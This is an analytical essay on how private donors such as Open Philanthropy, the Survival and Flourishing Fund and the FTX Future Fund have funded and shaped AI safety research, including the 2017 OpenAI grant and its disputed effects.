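MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, to see what an extra employee might contribute and to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its own advisers. Two of its four technical advisers read each of the four papers, and it also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result concerned "logical induction", a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone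 has proved or disproved them. MIRI had not yet written it up, so it presented the work in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and decision-makers then met for a day.

Reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. The advisers thought the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would not have time for enough discussion and would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, funders could not use the review to distinguish good work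 from bad.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy made this grant partly because it doubted its own review of MIRI, since Christiano, the adviser who had thought longest about the problems MIRI studied, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It also valued MIRI's unusual pessimism for adding intellectual diversity, and credited MIRI with writing in depth about how to align AI with human values as early as 2001. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. However, Open Philanthropy feared that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI safety.

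In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The increase was largely due to one reviewer, an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety, who was very positive about logical induction. That opinion would have made little difference if Open Philanthropy had averaged its reviewers' scores. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but that it now had firmer grounds for thinking the work might prove extremely valuable.

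Another $2.65 million followed in 2019. This time a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. A further $7.7 million in 2020 brought the total for the four grants to about $14.6 million.

These decisions fit the theory of hits-based giving, but it is hard to say what result would have counted against funding MIRI. Largely negative reviews led to a small grant, and one enthusiastic review led to a large one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. That limit was sensible, but Open Philanthropy did not say how strong the case had to be. A donor that expects most grants to fail learns little from any one failure, so it needs a rule like this for when to stop.

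### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, combines several people's judgements, without requiring them to agree, through a formal procedure called the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Each evaluator, or "recommender", sets a marginal value function for every applicant, which estimates how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant already has (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). For example, the first $100,000 might pay for a group's only researcher, and later money might matter much less. A computer program then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving some money to the applicant that recommender values most.

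Suppose that two recommenders, Anna and Ben, give out money in steps of $100,000 and value three applicants as follows:

| Applicant | Anna: first $100,000, then second | Ben: first $100,000, then second |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 9, then 4 | 1, then 0 |
| Policy group | 1, then 0 | 9, then 4 |
| Training course | 6, then 3 | 7, then 3 |

Anna goes first and funds the theory group, and Ben funds the policy group. If funding ended there, the training course would get nothing, although its average score of 6.5 is the highest of the three. On her second turn, Anna funds the course because she values it at 6 and more theory at 4. The course now has its first $100,000, so Ben values its next $100,000 at only 3 and gives the policy group a second grant instead.

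The recommenders then discuss their estimates, voting on which topics to cover, and revise their numbers until the last meeting ends. The funder also sets a value function for deferring to each recommender, and can change the final amounts or make grants outside the process. In the second half of 2023, the S-process recommended $223,000 for an MIT group to which Tallinn had already decided to give $1 million.

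The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how sharply recommenders can disagree. Twelve recommenders, divided into a main track and two smaller ones for fairness and freedom, recommended $34.3 million in total. Of the $1,607,000 for MIRI, $1,561,000 came from the three people on the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. Most of the money depended on MIRI raising matching donations. The fund also created an artificial recommender, which used the average of everyone's value functions and gave MIRI nothing. That result may not reflect the recommenders' average view of MIRI, because MIRI's needs may already have been covered, and Nate Soares of MIRI was on the Main Track and may have stood aside.

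The S-process protects a minority view only if at least one recommender holds it. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Zvi Mowshowitz described an earlier round in which he had been a recommender. Most of the money had gone to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement he feared was becoming "insider-biased". He still thought the fund's process was in many ways unusually good for its kind. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

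### Lessons from other fields

Open Philanthropy also studied how donors had built fields in the past. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016. He had been MIRI's executive director before joining Open Philanthropy. He mainly found that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals, "often work".

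Bioethics is the most encouraging case, and the one Muehlhauser studied most thoroughly. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, early funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on research centres and scholars. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, so when government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they turned to the new bioethicists. Muehlhauser thought the field would have grown much more slowly without the donors, but also that the donors had been lucky.

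The conservative legal movement in the United States is closer evidence for Karnofsky's approach. Muehlhauser relied on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, who found that the movement's successful donors funded a range of projects, learned from the results and trusted their own judgement of people over narrow measurements. They also changed course after a blunt 1980 report criticised most of what they had been funding.

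Cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology are cautionary examples of fields that stayed small despite decades of advocacy and some philanthropic support. Their advocates sought public support before doing much technical work, and disparaged neighbouring sciences, whose members then shut them out. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much this behaviour held the fields back, since their basic ideas may not be feasible. But Open Philanthropy had worried about similar behaviour at MIRI, and the risk of AI safety being shut out in the same way was a good reason to fund established academics as well.

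The case studies support building a field more strongly than they support funding unpopular ideas. The John A. Hartford Foundation helped expand American geriatrics with $451 million in grants, but geriatrics was already a recognised specialty with its own journals. Environmentalism grew mostly through small donors and popular support, and neoliberal economics had wealthy backers who stood to gain from its policies. A field can also grow without solving the problem it was created to address. Fields that disappeared early are less likely to have left histories for Muehlhauser to read, and he called most of his studies quick and impressionistic.

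### What the early grants produced

The 2015 competition was the first formal call for proposals in AI safety. It helped pay for a new AI policy centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. It also drew in established academics such as Thomas Dietterich, a member of the sceptical 2009 Asilomar panel, who received money for work on AI systems that can detect anomalies and explain themselves.

Open Philanthropy could be fairly sure that its $1.2 million had led the competition to fund more projects, since Musk's share was capped at $6 million. But it thought it fairly likely that other funders would have supported some of the projects anyway. It planned to follow the winners' publications, but didn't expect to judge confidently how successful the projects were, because the main benefits would come from the field's long-term growth.

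MIRI published its logical induction paper soon after Open Philanthropy's first grant, but the grant doesn't deserve credit for the result, which MIRI had already obtained and had presented to Open Philanthropy during the review. The later grants paid for researchers' salaries, but nobody knows how much MIRI would have raised from other donors without them.

The donors' influence on the whole field is even harder to separate from the effect of progress in AI, which was changing researchers' minds in the same years. But the grants paid dozens of researchers to work on AI safety years before the National Science Foundation issued its first call for such work, and some of those researchers might otherwise have worked on something else.

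## What reliance on a few donors does to a field

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70 percent of the money that known private donors gave to AI safety in 2025, and most of that came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its share of Manifund's total for 2026 is smaller but still more than half. If spending by developers and governments is included, its share in 2025 was somewhere between a fifth and a third. The 70 percent figure matters more to an independent nonprofit, which cannot draw on a company's payroll and may not want developers' money. Such a nonprofit has one very large potential donor and a handful of medium-sized ones.

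### Sudden loss of money

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI 2023). The fund supported anything that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, so AI safety received only part of this money.

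FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff resigned as the exchange collapsed. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the unpaid grants.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can often reclaim gifts it made in the two years before it went bankrupt, if it was already insolvent when it made them. This applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong, because the recipient gave the company nothing of equal value in return, so the creditors have a better claim to the money.

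FTX's lawyers pursued the largest gifts first and then worked down the list. They collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the forum post *FTX examiner report*, which also mentions demand letters to people who had received less than $50,000. These nonprofits worked on many causes. Stanford, for example, had received about $5.5 million, largely for pandemic research, and said it would return the gifts (Pollard, 2023). Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had received about $22 million and reached a settlement. The settlement papers said that suing many of the smaller groups to which Effective Ventures had passed money would have been uneconomical, according to a discussion in *Habryka's quick takes*. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has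 expired* explains. Until then, a cautious grantee had to treat money it had already received as a possible debt.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts when FTX went bankrupt. It ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It tried to raise money specifically to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined to contribute.

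Suppose an organisation spends $2 million a year, gets 60 percent of it from one donor and has reserves of $1.5 million, enough to cover nine months of spending with no income. If the donor stops giving, the organisation will be short $100,000 a month, so its reserves will last 15 months if nothing else changes.

| What else happens | Monthly shortfall | How long reserves last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | 15 months |
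| Other donors halve their gifts | $133,000 | About 11 months |
| A bankruptcy estate reclaims last year's $1.2 million | $100,000 | 3 months |
| The organisation immediately cuts spending by 30 percent | $50,000 | 30 months |

Even 15 months is less time than it sounds. If finding a replacement donor takes half a year and staff need three months' notice, the director has to start looking at once and decide on redundancies well before the money runs out. Reserves that another donor has restricted to a particular project may not help. A researcher living on a single grant has no other income if it ends.

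The field as a whole survived the loss of FTX money. Shazeda Ahmed, who was studying the AI safety community at the time, recalls in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she asked her co-authors why their work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. The community grew instead. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, which reduced the damage but left the field more dependent on its largest donor.

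Donors can also stop giving without going bankrupt. Most of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommended came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, which withdrew from several areas around 2024. Open Philanthropy said that in about a year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Campos and Schiff suggest that a broader base of donors would make the field more resilient. They are surely right, but recruiting small donors takes staff time, and it is hard to persuade them to fund technical research on a risk that may be years away.

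### Convergence on donors' views

A donor can shape what a field believes without telling anyone what to think. It funds people whose plans it finds sensible. Those people train newcomers and advise on later grants, and applicants notice which questions attract money. Eventually the donor may hear its own views from many apparently independent experts. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff argue that paying for training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations gave it many ways to express its strategic preferences. They also discuss the common criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

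The most detailed study of how the community's ideas spread is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and four colleagues. They began in 2022 by looking at whom the Future Fund supported, to understand what a sudden influx of money would do to a small, close-knit community. They then examined online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

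Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, discuss it on a forum, find a job through a careers site and then write forum posts that persuade other students. Researchers build quickly on one another's posts. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said recruits came disproportionately from a few subjects, including computer science, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy.

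The study explains how a shared outlook can sustain itself, but it is weaker evidence that donors caused that outlook. The researchers started with the grantees of a fund run by effective altruists, so they were likely to find effective altruists. They also didn't compare AI safety with a field that has many funders, and plenty of academic fields have a narrow intake and a standard reading list. Some Future Fund grantees were outsiders. Ahmed describes computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching and regarded it as just another grant. They hadn't looked into the funder's aims, so the money may have changed how they spent their time without changing what they believed.

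Ahmed also said that people who wanted to stop AI development until proper safeguards existed had relatively little money. This fits the idea that funding follows donors' views, since Open Philanthropy had mostly supported people who hoped to make AI safer as it advanced. But it could also mean that there were few groups for donors to fund that wanted to stop development.

Researchers can also converge on the same problems because those problems are useful. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems, such as systems that exploit flaws in their reward signal. Researchers could test ideas about these problems on existing systems, which is a good reason to work on them whoever is paying. But Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016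 paper, also advised Open Philanthropy, so it is hard to separate the paper's influence from the donor's.

*A genealogy of AI safety* offers some evidence against simple convergence. It compares grants with research attention and finds that the two rarely rise together. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while governance received more money than its publications would predict. If researchers simply followed donors, funding and attention should match more closely. However, the $1 million probably greatly understates funding for interpretability, because developers pay for much of this research themselves and general support grants often don't name a topic.

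Convergence is more dangerous when few outsiders check the results. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own institutions, the field escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Independent checking may be one of those strengths. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie was the only person coding the papers. The pilot did not report who funded them.

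In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, responded to the charge of conformity. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. He said grantees also often disagreed with one another and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. He added that Open Philanthropy rejected most proposals, for many different reasons, and that outsiders usually guessed the reason wrong.

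His reply rules out the claim that Open Philanthropy funded only people who agreed with it, but agreement could still have improved an applicant's chances. Imagine 1,000 equally good applicants, half of whom share the donor's views. If the donor funds 250 of those who agree and 100 of those who don't, it can truthfully say that it funded 100 people who disagree with it, even though agreeing raised an applicant's chance from 20 percent to 50 percent.

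To test Muehlhauser's reply properly, someone would need the rejected applications as well as the successful ones. Independent reviewers could score them with names and any statements about how dangerous AI is removed, and then check whether applicants who shared Open Philanthropy's views were funded more often than their scores predicted. The same comparison would be useful for renewals and grant sizes. Good Ventures' withdrawals offer another test. If researchers in the areas it left soon switched to topics it still funded, while similar researchers with other donors did not, its money probably influenced their choices.

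### Reluctance to criticise a funder

Criticism of a donor may help the whole field, but the critic takes most of the risk. An organisation with ten equal donors puts a tenth of its income at risk by offending one of them, while an organisation that gets 60 percent of its income from one donor puts all of that at risk. People who have never received a grant may also stay quiet because they hope to apply.

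Direct evidence of self-censorship is scarce because people who withhold criticism leave no record of it. In an online exchange with Muehlhauser, one critic accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people highly critical of it. But the critic guessed that Good Ventures was much less tolerant, and that publicly criticising the foundation or Moskovitz could affect whether it approved a grant. The critic gave no example of a grant lost this way, though such a belief can silence people even if it is false.

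Muehlhauser thought grantees should criticise AI companies more. He said frontier companies were creating enormous risks, praised whistleblowers and later posted examples of staff and grantees publicly attacking those companies. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not demand politeness towards AI developers, even though Moskovitz had invested in one. It is weaker evidence that grantees felt free to attack Open Philanthropy itself.

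Some people have openly criticized the large funders in long posts on effective altruism's own forums. One writer went through the staff of five AI safety grantmakers and found very little grantmaking experience from outside the movement. An anonymous survey of current, former and rejected grantees about whether they had withheld a specific criticism, and why, would provide more evidence about the people who kept quiet. Their answers could be compared with those of researchers who have many funders.

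### Weak public accountability

Voters can complain about a science agency to their representatives, who can question its officials and cut its budget. Private donors must obey tax and charity law, but they can largely ignore people who dislike their choices. This lack of accountability matters more when they fund work on public policy, because the resulting laws affect people who had no say in the grants.

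The Future Fund's grants show that a private fund may have little separation between the people giving money and those receiving it. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, whose listed advisers included the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who also advised the fund. The fund gave another $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement MacAskill co-founded. The grants may have been good, but a public agency would normally keep people with such ties out of the decision.

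Donors also fund congressional fellows and journalists. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, estimated in Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views this crowds out. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed raised a similar worry about philanthropic money that places journalists in major newsrooms. Both object that a few unelected donors can decide which experts politicians and readers hear from, though neither gave evidence that a particular fellow had changed a law or slanted a story.

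Even grantees may not know a donor's limits. When a reader pressed Muehlhauser, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors, and he said the shortage was of promising proposals, not money. Another commenter doubted this and thought Muehlhauser didn't know of most of the people who could do such work well. The first reader was more concerned with openness, arguing that when a field depends so heavily on one foundation, people need to know what it won't fund before they choose a career.

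Muehlhauser defended his team by saying that it spent almost no time advocating specific policies, and instead supported many groups that developed and debated them. Elected politicians still decide which advice to take. A more basic argument for letting donors ignore public opinion is that most experts dismissed extreme risks from AI in 2009, so a donor who needed broad approval would probably have funded no work on them. This argument is strongest for research and harder to apply to advocacy, where other people have to live with the donor's mistakes.

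### The political cost

Relying on a few rich people also gives opponents an easy way to dismiss a group without answering its arguments. In October 2023 Politico described a "sprawling web" of influence that Open Philanthropy had built in Washington. It reported that the grantmaker had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who worked on technology policy inside the government, and had given tens of millions to think tank researchers. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, attacked AI safety advocacy in similar terms, portraying it as a project of a few effective altruist billionaires.

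Readers were entitled to know the facts Politico reported about the money. But a policy isn't wrong because a billionaire paid someone to write it, and AI companies spend heavily on lobbying too. Muehlhauser acknowledged part of the problem when he said some groups could achieve more with money from other sources. Policy organisations outside the United States, for instance, might do better with local funders, and some grantees might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies.

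OpenAI used the courts to seek information about its critics' funding. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the company, was suing over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and OpenAI had countersued. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. These included the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

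Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena at his home while he and his wife were having dinner. It sought information about Musk, as well as private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief backing Musk, which raised questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with him. Kwon described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit.

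Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, and the group refused to hand over its private messages. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, also denied taking money from Musk and said he would gladly have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He said the company instead demanded details of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Musk's money, since Encode had taken a side in the case and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million a decade earlier. It explains much less well why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill or Johnston's contacts with reporters. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the affair did not "seem great". The subpoena did not stop the bill, SB 53, which California's governor had signed by the time Calvin made the subpoena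 public. But Encode had only a few staff and had to deal with the lawyers while the legislature was still debating the bill.

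## Safety donors as backers of AI developers

Several donors to early AI safety research also helped start the companies whose products the researchers worried about. Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's lead donor, met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, who also gave to the institute, was another important early investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

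A donor could reasonably fund safety research and also invest in AI developers. Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway may want its first builders to be people who take the danger seriously, and an investor gets to know those people. But the investment also helps them build it sooner. Another safety donor was then so alarmed by DeepMind's progress that he started a rival.

Elon Musk followed his gift to the Future of Life Institute by co-founding OpenAI in December 2015. His later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he suggested five people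 to govern the new laboratory's technology, including Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 Musk told a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Musk also insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. He eventually gave about $38 million, some of it as rent for OpenAI's offices, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI therefore had far less money than its publicity suggested when Open Philanthropy became a donor in 2017.

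### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million general support grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed that Karnofsky join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

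Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits of the grant to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It thought general support would probably do some good on its own, but the case for the grant depended on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, an organisation doing leading AI research would have far more influence than one that only studied the risks. It saw two clear examples, OpenAI and DeepMind. Working closely with one of them might improve careers for safety researchers, make the subject more respectable and teach Open Philanthropy about the field. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be able to react to events rather than bet on any one line of research.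 OpenAI had other donors, so the grant would not make it dependent on a single one.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreements with OpenAI, but it expected some to appear.

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one at the end of the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or how Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups, and how far the two agreed about the risks. A renewal would be justified only if OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or if Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its answers.

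Open Philanthropy disclosed some close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the public account of the grant before it appeared. The ties probably helped Open Philanthropy understand what it was funding, but they also left outsiders unable to judge whether it would have offered strangers the same terms.

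### What OpenAI gained

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI seemed trivial at the time, since it was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else in return for the seat, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so newcomers would read it as an endorsement.

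One of his readers objected that a pledge of $1 billion did not mean OpenAI had $1 billion, and this turned out to be right. OpenAI's nonprofit seems to have received about $133 million in total donations, of which Open Philanthropy would have given more than a fifth. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, estimated that expanding from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 would cost no more than $12 million for the chips and $5–6 million to run them for a year. One year of the grant would have covered over half of the total.

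The grant became more important when Musk stopped giving. He had been paying $5 million a quarter, twice Open Philanthropy's rate. In August 2017 his money manager held back a payment and Musk told him to keep holding it back, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got slightly less than $50 million. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) lists Good Ventures among the main donors. If Good Ventures paid the usual $10 million that year, it supplied about a fifth of the total.

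Microsoft was willing to support OpenAI on easy terms before Open Philanthropy did. In September 2016 it offered OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI evaluated and promoted Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous". Within days Microsoft had dropped the promotion requirement and was offering a $50 million deal that either side could end at any time. The discount may have cost Microsoft much less than the list price implies.

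Hoffman's worry about endorsement is harder to test. His readers pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and could hire almost anyone. One said she knew nobody who had taken the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was thinking of people who would choose where to put their efforts a year later and would see the same donor funding both OpenAI and most of the groups that might have criticised it.

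Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI. Nobody knows how many would have gone without the grant, and Amodei and Christiano were there before it. One defender of the grant guessed that such employees had made advanced AI arrive six months to three years sooner, a far larger effect than he attributed to the money. He did not think the grant had led most of them to join. But if he was even roughly right about their effect, a small influence on recruitment could have mattered more than the $30 million itself.

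### What Open Philanthropy gained

Open Philanthropy hoped to get information, a say in decisions and useful relationships. It had joined the board of a nonprofit, but OpenAI's leaders were already starting to doubt that a nonprofit could work. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing, and that by that summer its founders, including Musk, had agreed to create a for-profit company.

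Karnofsky learned of this early enough to object. On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's link to OpenAI, sent Musk a summary of a conversation with Altman. It described Karnofsky as "irked by the move to for-profit" and said he had possibly offered a larger donation if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million. Zilis was relaying what Altman had told her about Karnofsky, who had made no firm commitment. Still, this is the best public evidence that the board seat gave Open Philanthropy some influence, because Karnofsky knew about a major decision before the public did and could offer money to change it.

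OpenAI did put off the change, but mainly because Musk had ended the talks. He did so two days before Zilis's email, after Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told him they feared the proposed structure would give him absolute control. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. Its leaders had said they would eventually need $10 billion, so even $100 million from Karnofsky would have covered only 1 percent.

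Musk had given more than Open Philanthropy and had helped to found OpenAI, but he couldn't control it either. In OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash and that Moskovitz "donated but doesn't even show up personally". Musk left the board in February 2018 and had stopped all payments by 2020, according to Delouya, Gold and Maruf's *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (2026). Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Once investors were willing to pay that much, no donor could change OpenAI's plans by threatening to leave.

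Open Philanthropy's relationships with people at OpenAI outlasted its seat on the company's board, but many of those people moved to another company. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela, gave up the board seat in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic the same year, and Karnofsky now works there. Open Philanthropy had the close ties to a leading AI developer that it had wanted, but they were now with a competitor of OpenAI, the company it had funded.

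Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. In November 2023 she was one of four directors who voted to fire Altman. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, traces the crisis to growing disagreements between Altman and Sutskever, who was also a director. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered Altman a job. He was back as chief executive within a week, and Toner left the board.

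The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company together without him. This is a serious problem for the theory behind the 2017 grant, since even a majority of votes was not enough once the staff and the main investor sided with him. It is weaker evidence about Karnofsky's seat, because he had left two years earlier and directors may exert influence mostly through arguments that never reach a vote.

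When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Toner, a former director, said in a recorded deposition that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. She and another former director described raising concerns about the company's safety processes. Piedmont Exedra reported that a former safety employee, called by Musk's lawyers, and an expert on nonprofits also suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. These witnesses knew the company well, though the former directors had lost a bitter fight with Altman. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The verdict has little bearing on Open Philanthropy's decision, since the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity and enriched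 themselves, and the judge kept arguments about human extinction away from the jury.

In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company, after former employees had asked state attorneys general to intervene. Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed that October, the nonprofit controls and partly owns a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This formal structure is close to what Karnofsky seems to have wanted in 2017, but no public evidence links it to him or to the grant.

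It is also unclear how much control OpenAI's nonprofit has. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer told the jury the nonprofit was in charge in name only and had hired its first employees a month before the trial. He was arguing for his client, but other nonprofits have raised similar doubts about the nonprofit's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

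Christiano, who was named in the 2017 disclosures, has since returned to OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he announced in September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce it enough. Like Karnofsky, he hoped to help with oversight. He also wrote that joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, a position that is easier for an individual director to hold than for a donor of $30 million.

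### The dispute over the grant's effect

Critics argue that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI helped to start a race between AI developers. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed its competitors to move faster, which left less time to solve safety problems. If the grant contributed even slightly to that, they say, the harm could outweigh anything Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board.

Defenders reply that the grant did not speed OpenAI up, because OpenAI already existed and would have found the money elsewhere. They add that the grant may have delayed its move towards commercial funding, since without the $30 million it might have turned to investors and created its for-profit arm before 2019.

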